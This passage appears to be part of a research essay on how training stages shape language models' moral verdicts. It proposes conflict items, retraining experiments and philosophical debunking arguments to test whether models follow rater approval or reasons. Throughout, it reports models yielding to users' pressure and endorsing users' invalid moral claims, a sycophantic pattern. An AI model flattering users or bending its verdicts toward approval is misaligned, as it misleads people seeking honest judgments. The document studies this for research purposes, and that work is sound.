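The last pattern needs careful interpretation because the sibling models that Huang and Cai compared yielded to pressure on different questions. Two such models could still give the same verdicts when nobody pushes back.

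The answer may also differ by training stage and type of question. For example, a lineage's verdicts on promises might consolidate during SFT, while its verdicts on the user's own conduct drift during DPO. A single label for the whole lineage would hide the difference.

### When approval and reasons agree

The main difficulty in deciding between the explanations is that raters often prefer the verdict with the better reasons. In Olmo 3's DPO data, the labels seldom favoured an answer that accepted a false premise, and Blank and colleagues found that an answer endorsing a true premise beat one that didn't 87.3% of the time. A model trained on these labels would usually move toward the truth, whether it had learned to assess premises or only to produce the kind of answer the labels favour.

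The story about cookies for a friend with a nut allergy has the same problem. Almost any rater would prefer the answer that condemns using peanuts, so a shift toward "wrong" fits both explanations. The two can be distinguished only with conflict items, where raters approve of one verdict but the better reasons support the other.

### Finding conflict items

Researchers have to measure approval and reasons separately. To measure approval, they can write two answers to each dilemma that reach opposite verdicts but match in length, tone and quality of explanation, then have the people or models that rated the lineage's training data choose between them. About half of the DPO pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct model had no rater, because the larger Qwen model's answer was always labeled as preferred. For those pairs, the nearest equivalent of approval is a verdict that the larger model gives much more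 often than the smaller one.

Disputes with two sides are a good source of conflict items. Suppose someone borrowed a friend's camera, cracked the lens and returned it without mentioning the damage. Raters might prefer a reassuring answer when the borrower asks and a stern one when the friend asks. The facts are the same in both versions, so the reasons can't support both verdicts, and at least one version must be a conflict item. This argument doesn't depend on any particular moral theory.

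The set also needs items on which raters are too harsh. For example, a user might complain that a neighbour hangs out washing on Sundays, and raters might prefer the answer that agrees it is wrong. If raters always preferred the more lenient answer, a model that had simply become more lenient would appear to follow their approval.

### Who codes the reasons

Coders still have to decide which verdict the reasons support, and they shouldn't see the approval ratings, the model's answers or the hypothesis. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) describes a procedure that would work well here. Five annotators rated 242 pairs of short phrases without knowing whether the researchers had written each pair as moral, as normative in some other way, or as purely descriptive. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators chose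 the intended better version, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and the pair's median moral rating met a set limit. They fixed these rules before collecting any ratings, and 227 pairs passed.

It is reasonable to require strict agreement on verdicts, but much less so on reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, had three people code each of 500 items from ETHICS. The coders agreed on 88% of verdicts. They also marked the moral principles behind each verdict of "wrong". The overlap between two coders was the number of principles both marked divided by the number at least one marked. If one marked harm and honesty and the other marked honesty and promise-keeping, the overlap was 1/3. The average was 0.42 for everyday cases and 0.27 for questions about duties. An act can be wrong for several reasons, so low overlap doesn't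 necessarily mean careless coding. Machidon and colleagues therefore kept the whole distribution of reasons instead of choosing one as correct.

Coders should also mark the fact that decides the case. In one duty item, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." All the coders and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three coders called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. If coders have marked the deciding fact, a researcher can remove it from the story and check whether the model's verdict changes.

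Experts' lists of reasons are also incomplete. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote rubrics of criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 cases and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed every rubric. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) found that 44% of the expert rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule about keeping criteria general. Rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Rubrics written by models also included many considerations that the experts had left out, so a model shouldn't lose credit for a good reason just because it isn't on an expert's list.

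Coders will still disagree about some verdicts. If a share $q$ of them think the reasons support "wrong", the item can have the weight

$$w = |2q - 1|$$

With five coders, a unanimous item counts fully, a four-to-one split counts 0.6 and a three-to-two split counts 0.2. Reporting the result for the unanimous items alone is also useful, because a finding that depends on contested cases is much weaker.

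The approval ratings need different treatment, because disagreement among raters is part of what the model was trained on. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models tuned on 1,095 people's ratings of chatbot answers, with the ratings combined in different ways. Toxicity fell by 0.242 in the model tuned on every rating, by 0.158 in the one tuned on majority votes, and by only 0.039 in the one tuned on just the answers on which all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so the last model probably had far less training data, which may explain most of the difference. Still, a researcher who replaced the original ratings with majority votes could misjudge what the training rewarded.

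### A worked case

Suppose two assistants, Model A and Model B, were trained from the same SFT checkpoint, and between that checkpoint and release both shifted their verdicts on the same 240 dilemmas. For 160 of these, approval and reasons support the same verdict, and both models moved toward it every time. The other 80 are conflict items, where approval and reasons support different verdicts.

| | Model A | Model B |
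|---|---|---|
| Conflict items that moved toward approval | 60 of 80 (75%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| 95% interval | 64.5% to 83.2% | 21.1% to 40.8% |
| All items that moved toward the better-supported verdict | 180 of 240 (75%) | 216 of 240 (90%) |
| Score on a standard moral benchmark | 82% | 82% |

The benchmark scores can be equal because, on most benchmark items, approval and reasons support the same answer. Model A looks fairly good even across all 240 dilemmas, since three-quarters of its shifts were toward the better-supported verdict. Its tendency to follow approval is obvious only on the conflict items.

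A shift here means a change in log-odds larger than a new seed usually produces. Counting flipped verdicts instead would be a mistake, because each verdict can only flip away from its starting value. If the SFT checkpoint already gave the better-supported verdict on 60 of the conflict items, any flip on those items would be toward approval, whatever the cause.

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also use for proportions:

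$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $n = 80$, $z = 1.96$ and $p$ equal to 0.75 or 0.30. Neither interval includes 50%, the share one would expect if the shifts had no systematic direction. On these items, then, Model A moved mostly toward approval and Model B mostly toward the better-supported verdict, even though their benchmark scores are identical.

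Before relying on this result, researchers need to check whether Model A has just become more lenient. Suppose raters favour "acceptable" on 40 of the conflict items and "wrong" on the other 40. If Model A followed approval on all of the first 40 but on only 20 of the others, leniency may explain the result. If it followed approval on 30 of each, leniency can't explain it.

The items may also not be independent. If the 80 items are 20 stories in four versions each, and results for versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, they contain about as much information as 80 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 32 independent items. The intervals then widen to 58–87% for Model A and 17–47% for Model B. They still don't overlap, but Model B's interval now only just excludes 50%.

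Even if the result passes both checks, it doesn't show that raters caused Model A's shifts. Olmo 3 learned to yield from the contrast between two teacher models, although the preference labels favoured correcting users. A teacher that happened to share the raters' tastes could have produced the same 60 shifts. The result also doesn't cover the 160 other dilemmas, so it would be wrong to say that 75% of Model A's moral development was drift.

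Model B's 56 shifts toward the better-supported verdict don't prove that it responded to reasons, either, because it may have copied a teacher with better judgment. Comparing the effects of a relevant fact and a bare opinion on those 56 items would help settle this. Finally, the intervals describe variation between items, not variation between training runs, so another run with the same data might give a different result for either model.

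### Retraining experiments

To find the cause, researchers have to train several models from one checkpoint and change one thing at a time. The SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B would be a good starting point because the data for the next stage are public.

| Change | What stays the same | Expected under drift | Expected under consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the labels on conflict pairs | Prompts, answers and all other labels | Verdicts on new conflict items reverse as well | Verdicts move more easily when labels agree with the reasons |
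| Replace the raters | Prompts and answers | Verdicts follow each group's preferences | Verdicts stay much the same |
| Remove the reasons from the answers | Prompts, verdicts, labels and answer length | Little changes | The model responds less to relevant facts and transfers less to unlike cases |

Blank and colleagues showed that reversing labels can nearly eliminate yielding on factual questions. But reversing all the labels also rewarded the weaker teacher's answers, so the model could have learned any of the differences between the two teachers. A better experiment for moral verdicts would use one model to write both answers and would reverse the labels only on the conflict pairs. Bhatia and colleagues used a similar design for political positions, and their results depended heavily on the training method, so the experiment should use at least two training methods and several learning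 rates.

Ali and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of replacing the raters. They had different social groups rate answers from the same set, then tuned a separate model on each group's ratings, in each of seven model architectures. Models tuned on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives'. Changing the raters changed the models, but the difference in toxicity was small compared with the 0.242 reduction from tuning itself.

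Raters also disagreed a lot within each group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Two random halves of the same group might therefore produce somewhat different models too, so a study of moral verdicts should include that comparison as a control.

The groups need to disagree about the conflict items, or replacing one group with another can't change much. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), age made the largest difference to which chatbots people preferred. A model's rank changed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Those were general preferences, so a small pilot with the actual dilemmas would be a safer basis for choosing the groups.

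*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) gives a good reason not to have a language model play the new raters, although doing so would be much cheaper. Model judges received a demographic profile and rated text for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted the judges' ratings in the direction in which the real group differed from the average.

New raters can also change how far training moves the model, even over the same number of training steps, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) warns. A model that moved further might seem to have adopted its raters' views more fully. Researchers should therefore also compare the models at points where their output probabilities have moved equally far from those of the starting checkpoint.

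Kutasov and colleagues came closest to removing reasons when they compared training on examples of good conduct with training on examples that also explained it. Training with the explanations reduced misbehaviour much more, and the results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset. Selecting training examples by a reward model's score worked even less well than just keeping the examples of good conduct. They suspect that the reward model was a poor judge of such situations. Conflict items are meant to detect this kind of gap between approval and reasons. But they measured conduct, and the same experiment still needs to be done with moral verdicts.

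Each version of the training needs several seeds. Suppose the share of conflict items that move toward approval varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$ of 6 points. With $k$ seeds per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

or 4.9 points for three seeds and 3.8 for five. Because so few runs also give only a rough estimate of $s$, the difference has to exceed about 14 points with three seeds, or 9 with five, to be significant at the 5% level. Training the original version and the three altered ones with five seeds each would take 20 runs. That seems feasible, since Blank and colleagues trained 15 models just to compare pairs of teachers.

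The researchers should also write down in advance what each possible result would mean, as Liga and colleagues did before showing their new pairs to any model. Otherwise almost any outcome could seem to support the explanation they already preferred.

### Common misreadings

Many checkpoint studies treat one training run as if it represented the whole method. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each of their three set-ups once, so they attributed an effect to a design choice only if one of the two variants differed from the main run and the other didn't. This precaution is sensible, but an unusual seed in one variant could also produce that pattern.

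A saturated probe's accuracy can stay flat while the model's moral representations change, so it is also a mistake to treat a flat curve as evidence that they stayed the same. A change in a component labelled "moral" is easy to misread too. In all 14 models that Liga and colleagues tested, the attention heads that affected moral answers had as much effect on judgments about etiquette, prudence, aesthetics or evidence when the prompt contained the word "morally", and slightly more when it didn't. The features they had identified as moral responded mostly to the word itself. If such a component changes between checkpoints, the model may have changed how it evaluates things in general, or how it responds to the word "morally". Non-moral norms and prompts without "morally" are therefore useful controls.

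Researchers can also mistake learning a format for moral progress. Zhu and Lazar tested the same models in two ways on MoReBench cases. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote an analysis of each case, it scored 53.5% on the experts' criteria. When it wrote its own list of criteria, the list covered 86.2% of theirs. Because the weights were identical, the whole gap comes from the task and how it was scored. If SFT taught a model to answer moral questions with a list of considerations, its score might rise a lot without any change in its moral understanding. The list task may also be too easy, since a model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81.2% of the experts' criteria, not far below the 83.6% to 89.0% of three leading models. Testing later checkpoints in both formats would help separate the two effects, because a gain that appears only in the written analyses probably reflects presentation more than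 moral understanding.

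## Whether a training history can vindicate moral judgments

A researcher who has run all these tests on a lineage knows which verdicts drifted toward approval and which became better reasoned. Someone who asks the finished assistant whether it was wrong to return a friend's camera with a cracked lens still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Philosophers have long debated whether the origin of a person's moral belief can take away the grounds for holding it. Most of the recent debate concerns evolution, but the argument has the same structure when training is the cause.

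### The debunking argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

- Causal premise: some process explains why a person holds a belief.
- Epistemic premise: this process does not track the truth.
- Conclusion: the belief is unjustified.

Sinclair's *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* quotes a 2006 passage in which the philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates the idea with an imaginary pill. A woman believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discovers that somebody once slipped her a pill that produces this belief. The pill would have had the same effect whoever won, so she has no reason to hold the belief until she checks a history book, although the discovery doesn't show that the belief is false.

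Joyce thinks moral beliefs are in the same position, because evolution gave people a moral sense that helped them cooperate, whether or not its judgments were true. One objection is that evolution explains the capacity for moral judgment much better than it explains particular judgments. Joyce replies that beliefs about Napoleon would be just as doubtful if a second pill made people form beliefs about him in general, and random triggers in their surroundings determined which ones.

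Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs a similar argument at moral realists, who hold that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection strongly influenced what people value. If selection had no connection with moral truth, trusting those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists can reply that selection favoured ancestors who could see moral truths. Street prefers a simpler explanation, in which judgments such as "help those who help you" spread because they led to useful behaviour and their truth played no part.

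Kahane points out that even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that the belief it targets is false, and that it doesn't support the opposite belief, which may have an equally bad origin.

### Applying the argument to a model's verdicts

A model may not believe anything, so the conclusion needs rewording. If some part of training explains why the model calls an act wrong, and that part doesn't track whether such acts are wrong, then the model's verdict gives a user no reason to think the act is wrong.

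The fact that the training loss contains nothing about right and wrong isn't enough to debunk all of a model's moral judgments. The model learned arithmetic through the same loss, and its sums are mostly right because the people who wrote the training text mostly got theirs right. The hard question is whether people write about morality with anything like the same reliability, and we can't answer it by examining the loss function.

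The argument therefore has to go item by item. The table applies it to four invented verdicts.

| Verdict | What checkpoints and retraining show | What explains the verdict | What the epistemic premise still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanuts in an allergic friend's cookies: "wrong" | It forms in pretraining and survives reversed preference labels | Pretraining text | Whether people who write about such acts judge them well |
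| Hiding the cracked lens: "acceptable" when the borrower asks | It appears during DPO and reverses when the labels do | Raters' preferences | Whether those raters judge borrowers well |
| Keeping extra change: "wrong" | It appears during SFT and depends on which model wrote the answers | The teacher model | How the teacher acquired its verdict |
| A white lie about a gift: "acceptable" | Three of five runs with new seeds give "acceptable" and two give "wrong" | Chance | Nothing, since chance doesn't track the truth |

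Checkpoints and retraining help test the causal premise. They can rule out preference tuning as the source of the verdict on the cookies and identify it as the source of the verdict on the lens. But they can't show whether raters are good judges of borrowers. That requires studying the raters and deciding what borrowers owe their friends, which is a moral question. If the source is chance, no such study is needed, because everyone already accepts that chance doesn't track the truth. Even then, different results from different seeds may only reflect the model's uncertainty, in which case its log-odds should be close to zero.

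The causal premise also requires more than showing that something influenced the verdict. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics, but this doesn't discredit relativity. Similarly, the learning rate is among the causes of every verdict but doesn't by itself discredit any of them. Debunking the verdict on the lens requires showing that, given the raters' preferences, the facts of the case could make no difference to it. A reversal after relabelling is good evidence of this, and the evidence would be stronger if the verdict also stayed the same when the story made the borrower more or less to blame.

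Another difficulty is how to describe the process that produced a judgment. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, imagines a critic who says that her feminist views are only a product of her political education. She would answer that they come from reflecting on women's experiences, which is a better method than believing what one was taught. The critic would say that this answer already assumes her views are right, and Srinivasan sees no neutral way to settle which description is correct. Similarly, a model's verdict might be described as coming from "following raters" or from "following raters about allergies, which they know a lot about". The narrower process could easily be reliable even if the broader one isn't. Unlike with a person's education, researchers can at least retrain a model on different subsets of the ratings to find out which ones the verdict depends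 on.

A verdict can also track moral truth when the explanation for it doesn't mention moral truth. Sinclair's example is the judgment that it is wrong of Jones to torture someone. People make this judgment because the torture causes agony and they evolved to react to agony. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, then without the agony the act wouldn't be wrong and nobody would judge that it was. Similarly, a researcher might explain the verdict on the cookies entirely through activations at the word "peanuts" and the mention of the allergy, and the verdict would still track wrongness if the danger to the friend is what makes the act wrong.

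Evidence about what a verdict depends on is therefore more useful than evidence about when it first appeared. But this defence assumes that the danger makes the act wrong. Sinclair thinks the assumption is fair because the debunker has the burden of proof. The defence is less helpful to someone who consulted the model to find out what makes such acts wrong.

### Removing a doubt and adding support

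Learning that somebody calibrated a thermometer this morning gives a positive reason to trust it, while learning that it isn't stuck only removes a doubt. Srinivasan's example of a vindicating genealogy also gives a positive reason for trust, because her belief that she is in a lecture hall comes from seeing the hall with reliable eyesight.

Checkpoint studies are much better at removing doubts about a model's moral judgments than at providing reasons to trust them. If a user suspects that raters taught the model to condemn some practice, a researcher may be able to show that the verdict formed in pretraining and that later training didn't affect it. The user then has no more reason to trust the verdict than she had before she became suspicious. To give her one, the researcher would need evidence that the training process usually produces correct moral judgments. The best available evidence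 is the model's record on cases about which nearly everyone agrees after reflection, but that record is weaker evidence about disputed cases, which are the ones people are likely to ask about.

An unflattering origin doesn't have to discredit a moral judgment. In *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, Queloz (2022) mentions that James Watson admitted he wanted fame while looking for the structure of DNA. But he wanted to be famous for finding it, so his ambition gave him a reason to get it right. Training a model for approval could work the same way if raters approved only of well-supported judgments.

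Queloz, in *The Practical Origins of Ideas*, describes a tradition of using genealogies to work out what an idea does for the people who have it. Bernard Williams gives one in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). People need to share information because nobody can gather enough alone. Sharing works badly if they tell the truth only when it suits them, so a society has good reason to value truth for its own sake. A similar argument might vindicate a model's tendency to keep its verdict under pressure, because people who ask for a second opinion need one that doesn't just repeat their own. It wouldn't vindicate any particular verdict, since a model can also keep a wrong verdict under pressure.

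Queloz adds that a genealogy vindicates something only for people with certain values. Suppose a training history shows that raters rewarded reassurance. That would discredit the model for someone who wants an honest judgment of her conduct, but might make the model more appealing to someone who mainly wants comfort.

Williams also proposed a test that suits checkpoints unusually well. Srinivasan explains in *Whistling a Thin Tune* that, on this test, history vindicates an outlook if both the people who hold it and those who held the earlier one have reason to see the change as an improvement. Physics seems to pass, because Einstein's theory explains the evidence that supported Newton's and keeps Newton's theory as a special case, so a Newtonian would have reason to accept it. Williams thought that liberal ideas of equality fail the test, because defenders of the old French monarchy probably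 didn't share any aim that those ideas served better.

Researchers can't question the monarchists of the past, but they can still query an SFT checkpoint. They could show it the final model's verdict and reasons alongside its own, without saying which is which, and ask which answer is better supported. Some checkpoints would accept any confident argument, so the test also needs equally long arguments for verdicts that neither model gives. The earlier checkpoint's choice is more informative than the final model's, because post-training can change which arguments a model accepts at the same time as it changes the verdicts. Williams observed a similar pattern in history, where liberal forms of argument came into use together with liberal conclusions.

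Srinivasan objects that Williams requires science to satisfy only some earlier outlook but requires ethics to satisfy every rival. A lineage of checkpoints could meet the standard for science if the previous checkpoint endorsed the change. It could meet the standard for ethics only if models from sibling routes also endorsed the change, and models that disagree about a case might never do so.

### Bad starting points

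In reflective equilibrium, the usual method in moral philosophy, people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. A model whose verdicts and principles agree more at each checkpoint is doing something similar, at least outwardly. But Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argue in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the method can go wrong even when someone follows it perfectly. A person who starts out convinced that people must occasionally kill at random could keep that conviction by adjusting their other judgments and principles to fit it.

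Street has a related worry about evolution. People can test moral judgments only against other moral judgments, so if most of them are off track, reflection uses contaminated judgments to assess other contaminated judgments. Kahane imagines a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his own backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. This would be more consistent but even more pointless. Similarly, a model that tends to judge the person asking blameless could become more coherent by judging everyone else blameless too.

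Part of the answer is that reflection also uses facts, which don't depend on the moral starting point. A model that excused the peanut cookies because it represented nut allergies as mild should change its verdict when told that they can kill. Correcting the facts doesn't help with convictions like the one about random killing, which needn't involve a factual mistake.

Researchers can also vary the starting point, which is hardly possible with people. They could fine-tune copies of a base model toward opposite verdicts, give them all the same later training, and see whether they end up agreeing. If they do, the final verdicts don't depend on the starting point. But the shared later data may have produced the agreement, and that data could be just as bad as any starting point.

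Growing coherence can't by itself vindicate a model's moral judgments, but it does remove one reason to doubt them, because judgments that contradict each other can't all be right.

### Imitated reasons

The training text is full of people giving reasons, so a model can learn what a good reason sounds like and attach it to a verdict that has a different source. Kahane discusses a similar case, some writers' speculation that a painful skin disease caused Karl Marx's views on alienation. Even if it did, Marx might later have found good reasons for these views and kept believing them for those reasons, which Kahane calls post hoc justification. If the disease also led him to accept the reasons, they were only a rationalization.

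A model's verdict could have a similar history. Olmo 3 might have copied a verdict from DeepSeek R1 during SFT, and later training might then have made the verdict depend on the relevant facts. In that case, the copying would matter much less. But if later training only taught the model to write a matching explanation, the explanation is a rationalization. Removing the cited facts from the story helps to distinguish the two cases, because the verdict should change only in the first.

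Imitation doesn't always discredit a model's moral judgments. Children learn to give reasons by copying adults, and few people think this discredits every reason they give later. A model that imitated a careful reasoner well enough to reach the same verdicts on unfamiliar cases would have to respond to much the same facts. The objection is therefore strong when the only evidence is a fluent explanation, and weaker when the verdict changes appropriately in cases unlike the training data. However, a model that copied its verdicts from a teacher model also copied the teacher's mistakes, and Olmo 3's checkpoints contain no record of how its teacher, DeepSeek R1, came to make them.

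### Agreement between lineages

If models from several developers move toward the same verdict, one might conclude that they are all approaching the truth. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar argument about societies, many of which have become more liberal over the centuries on matters such as slavery and the status of women. He thinks the best explanation is that people have gradually come to see moral truths.

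Agreement is good evidence only if the parties might easily have disagreed if the answer had been different. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit on attitudes that everyone shares because of evolution. People would have these attitudes whether or not the attitudes were justified, so their agreement is no reason to think the attitudes are justified.

Suppose three models each judge a kind of case correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three say "wrong", the probability that they are right is

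$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If all three copied the verdict from the same web pages, it stays at 0.70, as if there were only one model.

Real lineages are probably somewhere in between. Developers collect much of the same web text, and some use the same models to write SFT answers or judge pairs of answers. These links are probably closer than those between most of the societies in Huemer's argument, although societies influence each other too.

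Agreement between models would mean more if they shared little training text. For example, one could be trained only on old books and another only on recent writing in a different language, which seems feasible for small models. The agreement would mean still more if the base models started with opposite verdicts and their developers used different teachers and raters. Even then, Williams would ask whether the truth of the verdict is part of the best explanation for the agreement, since both models might have learned a prejudice common in many cultures. Tracing a verdict back to human authors and raters also leads to their moral judgments, which nobody has fully explained.

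### Realism and constructivism

How far a training history can vindicate a model's moral judgments depends partly on what makes a moral judgment true. If moral realists are right, a model has no obvious access to moral truth except through people. It can draw new conclusions from people's judgments, but its history can show at most that it learned from those judgments faithfully and reasoned well, not that the judgments were right.

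Some realists are more confident than Street that people can answer her dilemma. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the doubts realists already faced. If people do track moral truth, then a model that faithfully learned their considered judgments would too, at least on similar cases.

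Constructivists think that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. In one version that Street describes, whether someone has a reason to do something depends on whether, in reflective equilibrium, she would judge that she does. Kahane points out that debunking arguments assume a moral truth that is independent of people's attitudes and that their beliefs could fail to match, so these arguments lose much of their force if constructivism is true.

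A constructivist should compare the model's verdicts with what people would endorse on reflection, because raters can approve of answers that aren't right. A rater who quickly chooses the reassuring answer about the cracked lens might choose differently after hearing from the owner. Researchers could test this by giving the original raters a sample of their comparisons again, with more time and accounts from both parties. If training moved verdicts toward the raters' second choices, a constructivist could count that as support, provided that the raters' attitudes are the ones that matter. A realist would still ask whether the second choices were any closer to the truth.

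However, constructivism has a problem with bad starting points. If moral truth is whatever survives someone's reflection, the person who believes in random killing seems to be right for herself. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the view.

Constructivism also doesn't make debunking arguments harmless. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up this belief after learning how evolution produced it, then constructivism implies that the belief is mistaken. Facts about a model's training could matter in the same way. People might accept an assistant's lenient verdicts until they learned that the leniency came from the votes of people judging their own behaviour.

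### How much a pattern should count

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds on whether a model tracks reasons or only imitates people who do. In this invented example, its explanations fit its verdicts better at each checkpoint, a pattern with a probability of 0.6 if it tracks reasons and 0.4 if it imitates. The probability that it tracks reasons becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.60$$

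Suppose the researcher instead finds that a user's bare opinion changes the verdicts as much as a relevant new fact does. This has a probability of 0.1 if the model tracks reasons and 0.7 if it imitates, so the result is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.125$$

or about 12%. The favourable pattern added 10 points and the damaging one took away more than 37. This might suggest that training histories are good only for debunking.

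But the researcher could also have looked for the damaging pattern and not found it. The probability of not finding it is 0.9 if the model tracks reasons and 0.3 if it imitates, so this result raises the probability that the model tracks reasons to 75%. The absence of the damaging pattern is better evidence than the presence of the favourable one, because better explanations are easy to imitate and resistance to bare opinions is harder to imitate.

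Some asymmetry remains, since finding the damaging pattern divides the odds by 7 and not finding it multiplies them by only 3. Let $a$ be the probability of the pattern if the model tracks reasons and $b$ its probability if the model imitates, with $a < b$. Finding the pattern changes the odds more than not finding it when

$$b(1-b) > a(1-a)$$

which means that $b$ is closer to one half than $a$ is. Here the two sides are 0.21 and 0.09. The asymmetry therefore holds when models that track reasons almost never fail the test, but a fair number of imitators pass it, perhaps because the items are easy or similar to the training data.

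A harder test could make passing more informative than failing. If 99% of imitators and 40% of models that track reasons failed it, passing would multiply the odds that a model tracks reasons by 60, while failing would divide them by only about 2.5. Researchers who want to vindicate a model's verdicts should therefore look for tests that imitators rarely pass, even if some good models fail them.

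The probability that a model tracks reasons also differs from the probability that it is right. Suppose a model that tracks reasons is right 90% of the time, while one that imitates is right 70% of the time on ordinary cases and 30% on cases where approval and reasons conflict.

| Result of the test | Probability that the model tracks reasons | Probability that it is right on an ordinary case | Probability that it is right when approval and reasons conflict |
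|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging pattern found | 12.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Damaging pattern not found | 75% | 85% | 75% |

The result makes little difference in ordinary cases, since imitators usually get those right too, but it makes a large difference when approval and reasons conflict. The 37.5% would even support the opposite verdict, although Kahane says that debunking a belief gives no support to its opposite. The support here comes from the added assumption that imitators are usually wrong about these cases, which nobody could know without already having a view about the right answers.

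### Debunking arguments in alignment

Dale and Saad ask what evolutionary debunking means for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They grant that debunking arguments are very controversial but think developers need to deal with them anyway, because even a doubtful argument can reasonably lower someone's confidence in a moral view. Aligning a system with human preferences doesn't avoid the problem, because if people would want to give up values that have a debunking explanation, a system that followed their preferences would have to take such explanations into account.

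One suggestion is to use debunking arguments to decide which preferences to exclude. For example, if evolution explains some people's hostility to outsiders, developers might exclude preferences based on it. Debunking arguments can also weaken the case for excluding preferences, such as those of digital minds, if people are biased against such minds because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any.

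Developers could extend this idea from evolution to preference data. Self-interest is one of the oldest debunking explanations, and it may be behind the Chatbot Arena votes for answers that endorsed users' invalid moral claims. A reasonable first filter would remove comparisons in which people judged their own behaviour. Deleting them might not remove their influence, though, since filtering Olmo 3's preference pairs didn't help when Blank and colleagues tried it against sycophancy.

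Models might also apply debunking arguments to their own values. Dale and Saad warn that a system that never encountered these arguments in training might change its values when it encounters them after release. Leaving them out of training probably wouldn't work, because their premises are scattered through ordinary text, and a capable system might infer from their absence that its developers were hiding something. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse, since people can invent one for almost any value. That leaves training it to accept some and reject others, but it might learn the wrong rule. For example, a system that learned to discount bias against other species might also discount people's special concern for their friends and families. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the system does.

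Open lineages allow a small test of how models respond to the training history of their verdicts. A researcher could tell the released model, accurately, that its verdict on the cracked lens appeared during DPO and reversed when the preference labels were reversed, then ask for the verdict again. As a control, the researcher could give it an irrelevant fact about the same training run, such as which building housed the processors. Debunking removes support for a verdict without supporting the opposite one, so the accurate history should move the log-odds toward zero but not past it. If the model switched to the opposite verdict, it would probably be responding to apparent criticism, much as it shifts toward a user's bare opinion.
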